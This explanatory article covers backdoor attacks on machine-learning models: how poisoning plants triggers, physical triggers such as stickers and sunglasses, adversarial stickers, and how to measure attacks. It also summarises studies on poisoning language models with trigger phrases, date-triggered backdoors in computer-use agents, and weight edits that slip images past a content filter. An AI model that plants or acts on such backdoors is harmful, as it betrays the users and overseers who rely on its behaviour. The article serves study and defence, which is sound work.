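# Physical Objects and Text Phrases as Backdoor Triggers in Vision and Language Models

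## What a backdoor is and how a trigger works

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model, either during training or by editing the model's internal numbers. It appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. An image classifier with a backdoor might name road signs correctly for months and then label a stop sign as a speed limit sign because someone has put a yellow sticker on it. In a language model, the trigger might be a phrase in the user's prompt. Many researchers call a backdoor a "trojan". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the closing report of a US intelligence research programme on the problem, describes trojans as dormant during normal testing.

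Most early research used digital triggers, which are pixel patterns added by editing an image file. A physical trigger is an object, marking or light in the scene that the camera records, and a phrase trigger is a word, phrase or sentence in a text. According to the glossary of the US standards agency, NIST (2025), a trigger must also be rare where the model normally operates, because otherwise it would activate the backdoor by accident and make users suspicious. An everyday object can meet this condition if it appears somewhere unusual, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign.

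### How a model learns a second rule

A classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers train it on examples that each pair an input, such as a photo, with a label, such as "stop". A loss function measures how far the model's answer is from the label, and the training algorithm changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the total loss. The model learns what a stop sign looks like only from these examples, so it picks up whatever regularities reduce the loss, whether the developers wanted them or an attacker put them there.

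Data poisoning takes advantage of this. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trigger goes together with a chosen answer, the target label. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the resulting training problem as one sum with two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta,x'_j,y_t)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

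Here θ stands for the weights and ℓ for the loss on a single example. The n clean examples are inputs x with their labels y. The m poisoned examples are inputs x′ that contain the trigger, all with the target label y_t. The poisoning rate, m/(n+m), is the share of training examples that are poisoned.

A hypothetical example shows why minimising this sum produces a backdoor. A developer has 2,000 clean photos of road signs, 400 of which show stop signs. An attacker adds 100 photos of stop signs with a yellow sticker, labelled "speed limit", so the poisoning rate is 100/2,100, or 4.8%. Suppose the loss is the usual one for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the label. This loss is about 0.05 when that probability is 95%, and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The table compares three rules the model could learn.

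| Rule | Loss on 2,000 clean photos | Loss on 100 stickered photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the sticker and call every stop sign "stop" | 100 | 460 | 560 |
| Call every stop sign "speed limit" | 1,920 | 5 | 1,925 |
| Call a stop sign "stop" unless it has a sticker | 100 | 5 | 105 |

A model that ignores the sticker behaves as its developer wants, but the 100 poisoned photos, fewer than one in twenty, then account for more than four-fifths of its total loss. Training therefore pushes the weights towards the sticker, the one feature that separates those photos from the other stop signs. The loss falls most when the model keeps doing the original task and makes an exception for the sticker. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) found that one sign-reading network had groups of artificial neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

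All 100 photos show stop signs, so the model may or may not extend the exception to other signs, for example by reading a stickered warning sign as a speed limit. *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes attacks that work only on inputs of one class from attacks that work on any input.

The poisoning rate can mislead when training sets differ greatly in size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents rather than a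 fixed percentage, large models are not much harder to poison than small ones.

### Why clean tests miss it

To score the sign model, a tester needs photos that were not used in training, such as 500 ordinary photos of signs and 100 photos of stop signs with the yellow sticker. Clean accuracy is the share of the ordinary photos that the model names correctly. Attack success rate is the share of the stickered photos for which the model gives the attacker's intended answer, here "speed limit". If the model names 475 of the ordinary photos correctly and calls 92 of the stickered stop signs "speed limit", its clean accuracy is 95% and its attack success rate is 92%.

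The developer does not know about the sticker and has only the 500 ordinary photos for testing. A model without the backdoor, trained in the same way on only the 2,000 clean photos, might name 476 of the 500 test photos correctly. A difference of one photo in 500 is no reason for suspicion. Testing on ten thousand more photos without stickers would measure clean accuracy more precisely but would give no information about the attack success rate, because the backdoor activates only when a sticker is in view.

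Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured both attack success rate and clean accuracy. They trained three simple kinds of classifier on small grey images of handwritten digits and clothing, using a white square of three by three pixels as the trigger and poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. Attack success rates ranged from 96.7% to 100%. Clean accuracy on the digits changed by at most 1.2 percentage points and rose slightly in a few runs. The largest loss on the clothing images was 3.3 points.

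For comparison, the same researchers gave randomly chosen training images wrong labels and no trigger. One classifier's accuracy on the digits fell by seven points, enough for a developer to notice, although another's fell by less than one point. The images were tiny and the trigger was digital, so the success rates are weak evidence about stickers in front of cameras. The experiment does show that one of the two scores can change greatly while the other barely changes.

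*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can put a backdoor into any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof rests on standard cryptographic assumptions, and the trigger is a slight change to the input that depends on the key. A sticker trigger needs no key, so anyone who happens to photograph a stop sign with the sticker on it can set off the backdoor. It is still hard to find because a tester does not know which of countless possible objects to try.

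### Why an honest model has to take the same test

An attack success rate of 92% does not by itself prove that the model has a backdoor. The sticker may cover part of the word "STOP", or the stickered photos may be darker or taken from further away than the others. Any of these could cause a model without a backdoor to give a wrong answer. Testers can measure this effect by running a clean model, trained without the poisoned examples, on the same 100 stickered photos. If it calls 8 of them "speed limit", the poisoned examples account for the remaining 84 percentage points. If it calls 80 of them "speed limit", most of the errors would occur without any poisoning.

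Published work on text has run into this problem. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined attacks whose trigger was a writing style or sentence structure, and also tested the triggered texts on models without a backdoor. The results below are for BERT, a widely used language model, on a standard test in which the model judges whether a text is positive or negative.

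| Trigger | Honest model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inserted text | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 points |
| Sentence structure | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 points |
| Poetic style | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 points |

All three attacks look strong when only the poisoned model is considered, but the poetic trigger's success rate is only about 14 points higher on the poisoned model than on the clean one. Shen and colleagues traced the clean model's errors to two causes. Rewriting a sentence as poetry often produced text unlike anything in the training data, and it sometimes changed the meaning so much that the attacker's target label became correct. They propose measuring a backdoor's strength by the difference in success rate between the two models.

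Models trained on clean data can also learn accidental triggers. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. If many speed limit signs in the clean photos had yellow maintenance tags, a model trained on them might be more likely to predict "speed limit" whenever an image contained yellow, and only the comparison would reveal this.

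The measured attack success rate also depends on which test images are counted. Wenger and colleagues, who studied face recognition with ten volunteers, report a rate of about 10% in their reference runs without a trigger. This is what one would expect if a tenth of the test photos already show the target person. Khan and Abusaqer avoid this problem by excluding test images that already belong to the target class.

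To check how precise the trigger was, Souly and colleagues tested some of their poisoned models with phrases that were similar to the trigger but not identical. An equivalent test for the sign model would use stop signs with a blue sticker. If the model also classified those as "speed limit", it would have learned to respond to stickers in general, and accidental activations would be more likely.

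### Who can plant a backdoor, and who can set it off

After a backdoor is planted, someone or something must still present the trigger to the model. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the data the model receives in use. The difficulty of presenting the trigger depends largely on the attacker's position.

An attacker who contributes data has the least control. In Wenger and colleagues' experiments, this attacker can add a small number of mislabelled photos but does not control the training process or know the finished model's weights. Such an attacker still has many opportunities. Developers of language models collect text from the public web, and Souly and colleagues note that developers often also get training data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Abad and colleagues mention a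 more indirect route, in which the attacker puts stickers on real stop signs and hopes that someone will photograph them for a training set.

To use the backdoor, the attacker must find a deployed model that learned from the poisoned data and then get the trigger into its input. A digital trigger requires access to the software that handles the camera's images. With a physical trigger, the attacker only has to wear the object, hold it or stick it to a sign.

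A company hired to train a model controls the whole training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to build a classifier for loan applications, then tests it on data the bank has held back. The firm knows who its customer is and what the model will be used to decide, so it can plan in advance how to use the backdoor. In their example, the firm doesn't need to apply for a loan itself, because it sells applicants a service that tells them which small details of an application to change, perhaps the last digits of the amount, so that the bank's model approves it.

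Someone who publishes a model for download has the same control over training but does not know who will use the result. Anyone can upload a model to a public repository. Users routinely adopt such models based on published test scores, according to *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that carry out tasks on a computer. A publisher who learns that a particular service runs the model can send that service triggered inputs. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by editing a model's weights without any training. Their paper, *TrojanMaxxing*, describes a publisher who uses triggered inputs to get forbidden images past a content filter.

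The publisher can also choose a trigger that occurs without any action by the attacker. In *SilentCall*, the trigger is a date, and the attacker has no influence over users' prompts or the computers that run the model. Once that date arrives, the condition is met on every machine that gives the model the date. This is an exception to NIST's rule that the attacker must control the inputs, and it suggests that common events deserve as much attention as objects that an attacker brings to the scene.

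The attacker's position also affects what the poisoned examples can look like. In dirty-label poisoning, the altered examples have wrong labels, like the stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit". This links the trigger directly to the target, but anyone who looks through the training photos can see that the labels are wrong.

In clean-label poisoning, every altered example keeps its correct label. The attacker might put the yellow sticker on real speed limit signs so that the model learns to treat the sticker as evidence of "speed limit". NIST notes that such attacks typically need more poisoned examples but are more realistic, since an attacker who can supply data often can't control how others label it.

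## Pixel patches, physical triggers and adversarial stickers

Digital triggers, physical triggers and adversarial stickers can look alike in a picture, but they differ in whether someone has tampered with the model and whether the attacker needs access to the image file when the model is in use. A digital trigger might be a yellow patch edited into an image of a stop sign, while a physical trigger might be a real yellow patch stuck on the sign. Either can make a tampered model misread the sign. An adversarial sticker has a pattern designed to fool a model, and it can work on one that nobody has tampered with. Only the digital trigger requires access to the image file.

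| | Attacker edits the image file | Attacker changes the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tampered with the model | Digital trigger | Physical trigger |
| Honestly trained model | Adversarial changes to pixels | Adversarial sticker |

Digital triggers can't be used for attacks in real time, according to *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022), because the attacker has to edit each picture before the model classifies it. Physical triggers don't have this limit because they are already in the scene. They are usually objects, though *FIGhost* (2025) describes triggers made with fluorescent ink or laser light.

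An adversarial sticker is also physically present in the scene, but it works on a model whose training was not tampered with. NIST classes such stickers as "evasion", its term for attacks that alter only the inputs of a trained model. The remaining cell in the table covers pixel changes that fool an untampered model, which involve no backdoor and have a large, separate literature.

The attacker's work also runs in the opposite direction. To plant a backdoor, the attacker chooses a sticker and training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to fit it. To make an adversarial sticker, the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the sticker. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

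$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\ell(\theta,\;x+\delta,\;y_t)\,\big]$$

The loss ℓ and the target label y_t are as before, x is a photo of the sign, and 𝔼 is an average over photos from different distances and angles.

The attacker has limited control over how the pattern looks because this calculation produces it. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), a study of backdoors in object detectors, notes that the pattern normally depends on the model under attack and may look suspicious, while a backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary object. However, to plant a backdoor, the attacker needs access to the training data or the model beforehand.

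A defence against adversarial stickers might not stop backdoors. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers solve the problem of adversarial inputs, because neural networks are supposed to recognise particular properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently.

### BadNets and the stop sign

The stop sign with a yellow sticker comes from *BadNets*, which NIST names as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues, at New York University, considered a customer who pays another company to train a network or downloads one already trained. The customer chooses the network's architecture, so a malicious trainer cannot add a separate part to detect the trigger and must encode the backdoor in the network's weights.

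BadNets first tested backdoors on images of handwritten digits. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the ordinary images. The paper tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. The error rate on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the model gave at least 99.9% of the triggered images the false label.

The road-sign experiment used Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, which is a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and names each one. The training data contained 8,612 images of US traffic signs, classed as stop, speed limit or warning signs. Gu and colleagues tried three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They pasted the trigger into copies of training images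 and relabelled the stop signs in them as speed limit signs. They scaled the trigger to the size of the sign but could not tilt it to match the sign's angle, which the data did not record.

| Network | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
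| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average clean accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points, and with the flower it rose slightly. But accuracy on speed limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell with every trigger, and by 12 points with the bomb. A customer who compared the accuracy for each class with that of a network without the backdoor might have become suspicious, but could not have identified the trigger from those figures.

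These tests used digital triggers, like those in the training images. To test a physical trigger, Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

This photo showed that a backdoor learned from edited images can respond to a real object, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens. The 95% is the network's confidence in a single answer, not the attack's success rate, and the photo covers only one distance, angle and kind of light. Three years later, when Wenger and colleagues introduced their face-recognition experiments, they listed only two earlier physical tests of backdoors, including this photo.

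Another experiment in *BadNets* includes a comparison with a clean network, which is necessary for interpreting an attack success rate. The yellow square was meant to make the backdoored network give any sign a randomly chosen wrong label. Gu and colleagues also tested the clean network on signs with the square. Its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the square caused some errors without any backdoor. Accuracy fell most on speed limit signs, from 88.3% to 72.6%, perhaps because a square at the bottom of the sign can hide part of the number.

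The backdoored network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. On signs with the square, the backdoor therefore accounts for about 81 points of the difference between the two networks. An accuracy of 1.3% is far below what guessing among three classes would produce. To be wrong so consistently, the network must still be recognising the sign and then outputting a different class.

### What survived retraining on Swedish signs

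Many developers download a trained network and retrain part of it for their own task, which is called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor would survive this. They retrained the backdoored US network to sort Swedish signs into five classes, using only images without the trigger. As was common practice, they kept the early layers, which pick out visual features, and retrained the last three layers from scratch.

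| Network retrained on Swedish signs | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 points |
| From the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
| From the backdoored US network, strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 points |

The backdoor survived retraining in a weaker form. The neurons that responded to the trigger in the US network were in the layers the user kept, and they still became active when the trigger appeared on a Swedish sign. The new final layers were trained without those neurons active, which probably explains why the trigger now caused scattered errors. The network classified 61.6% of the triggered signs correctly, compared with 1.3% before retraining. On clean signs, it was slightly more accurate than the network built from a clean US network, so a user would have had no reason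 to reject it.

For the strengthened version, Gu and colleagues amplified the signals to the trigger neurons before passing the network on. They tried several strengths, and the table shows one of them. The paper's abstract reports that the trigger lowers accuracy by 25% on average after retraining. This matches the gap on triggered signs between the strengthened version (45.1%) and the honest network (70.2%). The unmodified backdoor lowered accuracy by about half as much. Strengthening also made the attack easier to notice, since accuracy on clean signs fell 4.4 points below the honest network's.

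They also looked at how a tampered network might reach its users. The Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular repository at the time, held 39 models. One model's file did not match its published checksum, a short code for checking that a file hasn't been changed. None of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspect that someone had updated the file without updating the checksum, but a malicious replacement could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

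### Adversarial stickers on an honest model

In the same year, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) showed that stickers could make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign without any change to the model. The researchers trained two sign classifiers without backdoors, then calculated stickers to fool them. They assumed that the attacker knows the classifier's design and all its weights. The best-known version is a set of black and white rectangles on a real stop sign, designed to look like graffiti or street art.

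In the laboratory, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The first classifier, which distinguished 17 kinds of US sign, labeled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photos, though sometimes by a small margin. From one position, it gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%. Stickers in the shape of the words "LOVE" and "HATE" produced the intended answer in only 10 of 15 photos.

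For the road test, the researchers fixed a smartphone to a car and drove at up to 20 miles per hour towards the sign, which a team member held in a mostly empty car park. They took every tenth frame of the video, and the classifier gave the attacker's intended answer in 84.8% of these frames. Most of the attack's failures came within about 5 feet of the sign, when a car could no longer have stopped in time. A second classifier, with its own set of stickers, gave the attacker's intended answer in 80% of laboratory photos and 87.5% of road frames.

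Eykholt and colleagues also filmed a stop sign without stickers, and the classifier read every frame correctly. This rules out distance, angle and motion as causes of the errors. It does not show whether the errors came from the calculated pattern or from covering parts of the sign with black and white paper. Random stickers of the same size would test that. However, paper that only hid the lettering would be unlikely to produce the same wrong class out of 17 from every position.

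A more serious limitation is that the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped less precisely, the share of pictures with the intended answer fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second, although most of the other answers were wrong too. A car has to find the sign in a street scene before reading it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the same images and videos through two ordinary object detectors, which detected the stickered signs about as well as normal ones. They suggest that a detector's boxes are never quite accurate, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box and loses its effect.

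One of those two detectors was Faster R-CNN, the design that Gu and colleagues had used for their backdoor. Trained without a backdoor, it recognised stop signs covered in stickers that researchers had calculated for a different model. In *BadNets*, a plain square was enough to cause an error because the network had been trained to respond to it. The comparison is rough because the two networks had different training data.

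Lu and colleagues were right to include "currently" in their title, because a later attack did fool a detector. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) confirmed that the original stickers were not enough, then presented a modified method whose posters and stickers made a detector miss a real stop sign. Other stickers made it detect stop signs that weren't there. Researchers have since tried adversarial markings on commercial cars, as the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) records.

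### Cases that test the definitions

The yellow square in *BadNets* was a digital trigger in the training images and a physical one in the photo of the real sign. "Digital" and "physical" therefore have to describe how the attacker presents the trigger when the model is in use, regardless of how the attacker made the training images. Wenger and colleagues (2022) mention a similar attack on a lane-detection system, in which the attackers poisoned the data with edited images and later activated the backdoor with real traffic cones.

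Editing the trigger into images saves the attacker a lot of photography, but a printed trigger may not work as well as the digital one. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that backdoors trained with a pattern whose appearance and location were fixed became much less effective when either changed.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) instead sorts triggers by what they look like. It groups edited-in patches and printed stickers as "patch-based" triggers, and calls clothing colours and background objects "semantic". These categories do not show whether an attacker needs access to the image file.

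A trigger does not have to touch the object that the model misclassifies. Wenger and colleagues' 2022 paper gives the example of a model that misclassifies a coffee cup when there is a plant beside it. The plant is a physical trigger because it is in the scene and the model has a backdoor.

The attacker may not need to take or edit any photos. In the same paper, the researchers searched public image collections for pictures in which two objects already appeared together, such as a guitar and jeans, and changed only the labels. On average, their backdoored models gave the attacker's label to 68% of images with the trigger object, while models without the backdoor never did.

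Without such a comparison, an error that depends on a background object is weak evidence of a backdoor. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), a critique of how researchers choose attack scenarios, cites a finding that moving an object around in the background can occasionally make a detector with no backdoor miss or mislabel other objects.

Worn and vandalised signs cause errors without any attack on the model. *ShapeShifter* (2018) shows ordinary photos of stop signs that a person would have recognised but a detector mistook for something else. The signs had graffiti or stickers on them, or were partly hidden by the elements. The graffiti was probably not meant to fool a neural network, so these signs are neither triggers nor adversarial stickers, even though Eykholt and colleagues deliberately made their adversarial stickers look like vandalism. Someone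 who finds a defaced sign that a car has misread cannot tell from its appearance whether it carries a trigger, an adversarial sticker or ordinary vandalism. Running the same photo through a model without a backdoor would help to identify a trigger, but distinguishing an adversarial sticker from vandalism is harder, because both can fool such a model.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game* also asks why an attacker would use subtle stickers when knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. This is a good argument against treating stop signs as a likely target for adversarial stickers, but it applies only partly to backdoors. A Post-it note used as a trigger affects only cars with the backdoored model, and human drivers still see a stop sign, whereas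 a bag affects every driver and is obvious to anyone who passes. However, the attacker must have planted the backdoor first, which takes far more effort than covering the sign.

The hardest case is a false association that a model learns from ordinary data, with no attacker involved. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues found 315 such "natural backdoors" in 56 normally trained models from the internet. Existing scanners for planted backdoors could detect at most 65 of them. Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker who discovers one can exploit it in the same way.

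Reese and colleagues use "natural trojans" in one chapter heading of their report, but in the text they prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the model. A backdoor, as defined here, is something a person plants, so an accidental association is not one. Someone who exploits such an association with an object in the scene is attacking a model that nobody has tampered with. The attack therefore belongs in the same cell of the table as an adversarial sticker, except that the attacker found the object instead of designing it.

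A planted backdoor and a natural vulnerability can both make a car fail to stop, but a company might respond to the first by replacing its data supplier and to the second by collecting more varied photos. Reese and colleagues warn that a detection tool may flag a clean model as backdoored because of a natural vulnerability. This problem may be fundamental. NIST cites a result showing that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from naturally occurring features in the data without further assumptions about the attack. An investigator may therefore have to trace where the training data and the model came from.

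## Everyday objects as triggers in image classifiers

A pattern edited into an image file reaches the model exactly as the attacker drew it, but a real object, such as a yellow sticker, produces somewhat different pixels in every photo. The camera's distance and angle vary, as does the lighting, and software may then crop, shrink or compress the photo. A useful backdoor has to respond to the object in all of these photos.

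Li and colleagues measured how small a change to the trigger can weaken a backdoor trained on a fixed pattern. They trained two standard classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel black and grey square in the same corner of every poisoned image. With the square in that corner, the attack success rate was 100%. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the rate to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also cut the rate sharply, while lightening them made little difference.

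This happens because every poisoned training image had the same pixels in the same place. A model that responds only to that exact arrangement therefore gets as low a loss as one that recognises the square anywhere.

Li and colleagues also mirrored the test images, which moved the square to the opposite side and reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 1%. Mirroring didn't affect another attack, whose trigger looks the same in a mirror (its success rate was 95.6% before and 95.7% after on one of the two classifiers). This suggests that mirroring disabled the first backdoor because it changed the trigger, not because it disables backdoors in general.

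Their remedy is to vary the poisoned images during training. In the notation used earlier, the training problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\,\ell(\theta,\,T(x'_j),\,y_t)\,\big]$$

where T is a random change to the image, such as mirroring it or shrinking it slightly. Computing the average over all possible changes would take too long, so Li and colleagues apply one randomly chosen change each time. A rule tied to one position now produces a high loss whenever T moves the square, and training pushes the model towards a rule that covers the whole range. Adversarial stickers rely on a similar average over viewing conditions.

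With this change, the square worked on 100% of mirrored and shrunken images. This is a best case, because the model had trained on images altered in the same ways. Li and colleagues also printed a few triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The model trained on varied images gave the attacker's label every time, while the ordinary backdoored model failed. The test was too small to give a meaningful success rate.

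### Seven objects on ten faces

The most detailed test with real objects is the face-recognition study by Wenger and colleagues. They used a phone to take 3,205 photos of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors and against various backgrounds. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 photos and one of seven ordinary objects as a trigger in the other 2,670: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings.

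The model was trained to identify the person in a photo. To plant a sunglasses backdoor, the researchers took photos of the volunteers in sunglasses and labelled them all as one target person, so that the model would identify anyone wearing the sunglasses as the target. At a poisoning rate of 25%, the training set contained roughly 140 mislabelled photos and 428 clean ones. The researchers repeated the attack with each of the ten volunteers as the target, using three network designs, and averaged the results.

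| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

Apart from the earrings, only white tape on DenseNet fell below 90%. These results come from photos of real objects on real faces, so they are much stronger evidence than the single Post-it photo in *BadNets*.

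Wenger and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible. That is fair for VGG16, where accuracy stayed at 98% or more for every object except the earrings. The other two designs did less well. Clean models scored 99–100%, but ResNet50 dropped to 90% with the dots or either tattoo, and DenseNet scored between 90% and 94% with every effective trigger except sunglasses. A developer with a clean model for comparison could well notice such a loss.

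The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. On VGG16, the success rate rose quickly with the poisoning rate and then levelled off at 98% or higher, and the researchers conclude that an attacker needs to poison 15–25% of the training set. Earrings were a poor trigger even at a poisoning rate of 40%, where the attack succeeded only 80% of the time and accuracy on clean images had dropped to 75%.

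A smaller experiment suggests that the attack also works on objects other than faces. The researchers put a yellow smiley sticker on everyday objects such as backpacks, coffee mugs and running shoes, and trained a VGG16 network to recognise nine classes of object. Attack success and clean accuracy both settled at around 90% once the poisoning rate reached 5–10%.

### Why earrings failed

Earrings were less effective triggers than tattoos, which are also small but worked almost perfectly. Wenger and colleagues suspected that the earrings' location was the reason. They made class activation maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that contribute most to a classifier's answer. Even when the model had an earring backdoor and the photo included earrings, the important regions were on the face itself.

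To test this, they edited the photos to move the earring and trained new models for each position. The success rate fell as the earring moved away from the centre of the face. They also moved the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck and trained new models. The results for VGG16 are below.

| Trigger | Success, on the face | Success, off the face | Clean accuracy, on the face | Clean accuracy, off the face |
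|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99% | 69% | 100% | 91% |
| Bandana | 98% | 72% | 100% | 93% |
| Sunglasses | 99% | 81% | 100% | 90% |

An earring in the middle of the face triggers the backdoor as well as sunglasses do, but sunglasses at the neck are much less effective. For this network, the trigger's position matters more than the type of object.

The results were less clear for the other two model designs. On DenseNet, sunglasses worn at the neck succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 95% on the face, and moving the bandana to the neck lowered its success rate by only three points. But clean accuracy fell from 98% to 82% with the sunglasses and from 94% to 64% with the bandana. Wenger and colleagues think that when a model can't make good use of the object, it links other facial features in the poisoned photos to the target, and so mistakes people for the target whether or not they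 are wearing the trigger.

This also makes the 85% for earrings on DenseNet less impressive. That model's clean accuracy was 63%, and when it was wrong, it tended to predict the target. Part of the 85% must therefore come from people it would have misidentified as the target even without earrings.

The training method may also have contributed. The researchers started from networks that could already recognise faces and retrained only the last two layers. The earlier layers could not adapt to the new trigger. They had learned features for identifying faces, and ears and necks are probably of little use for that. A network trained from scratch on the poisoned photos might learn to respond to earrings more easily.

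### Worse photos and weaker attackers

Security cameras often take less clear pictures than a phone held at a sensible distance, so Wenger and colleagues blurred, compressed or added noise to the test photos, without retraining the models. The sunglasses and the bandana kept high success rates even when the distortion visibly reduced clean accuracy. For some of the smaller triggers, success rate and clean accuracy mostly fell together. Large objects across the face probably did better because they are still recognisable in a photo too poor to tell one person from another. By contrast, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* notes that hiding a trigger better often makes it more fragile under strong physical changes.

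They also used a different phone to film volunteers wearing the bandana in a place that did not appear in the training photos, then used software to crop the faces from the video. The attack's success rate was 95%.

Another experiment gave the attacker less control over the data. The researchers combined their ten volunteers with 65 public figures from an existing collection, and the attacker supplied photos of only the volunteers. A quarter of the attacker's photos showed the trigger, and the target was one of the public figures. On VGG16, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time with sunglasses, 99% with the filled-in tattoo, 98% with the bandana and 97% with the outline tattoo. The success rate fell to 85% with the dots, with large differences between targets, and from 98% to 68% with white tape. In a few tests with up to 500 people, the rates for sunglasses and the bandana stayed above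 95%.

An attacker may not be able to photograph anyone wearing the trigger, so Wenger and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't require it. They photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out and pasted them onto clean portraits. They then trained models on the edited portraits and tested them on photos of people wearing the real objects. The real objects triggered the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones.

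Differences in method may explain why this result differs from that of Li and colleagues, whose edited pattern stopped working after a shift of a few pixels. The pasted objects were photos of the real ones, much larger than nine pixels, and sat where a person would wear them. The researchers also randomly rotated, shifted and mirrored their training photos, including the poisoned ones. This is a common way to enlarge a small dataset, and it is also very close to the remedy that Li and colleagues propose.

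### When similar objects set off the backdoor

A backdoor that still works when the trigger's appearance changes may also respond to similar objects. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that activated it most often. Where people wear hats, they could set off such a backdoor by accident, making it hard for an attacker to keep secret.

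The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean, correctly labeled photos, so the model had to learn to distinguish the trigger from those glasses. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the models, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time.

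The clean photos therefore affect what counts as the trigger as much as the poisoned ones do. Adding correctly labelled photos of people in five other bandanas made the bandana backdoor much more selective, though some accidental activations remained. An attacker who only contributes data also can't fully predict how broad the backdoor will be, because that depends on what other people are wearing in photos the attacker has never seen.

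### Harder camera conditions

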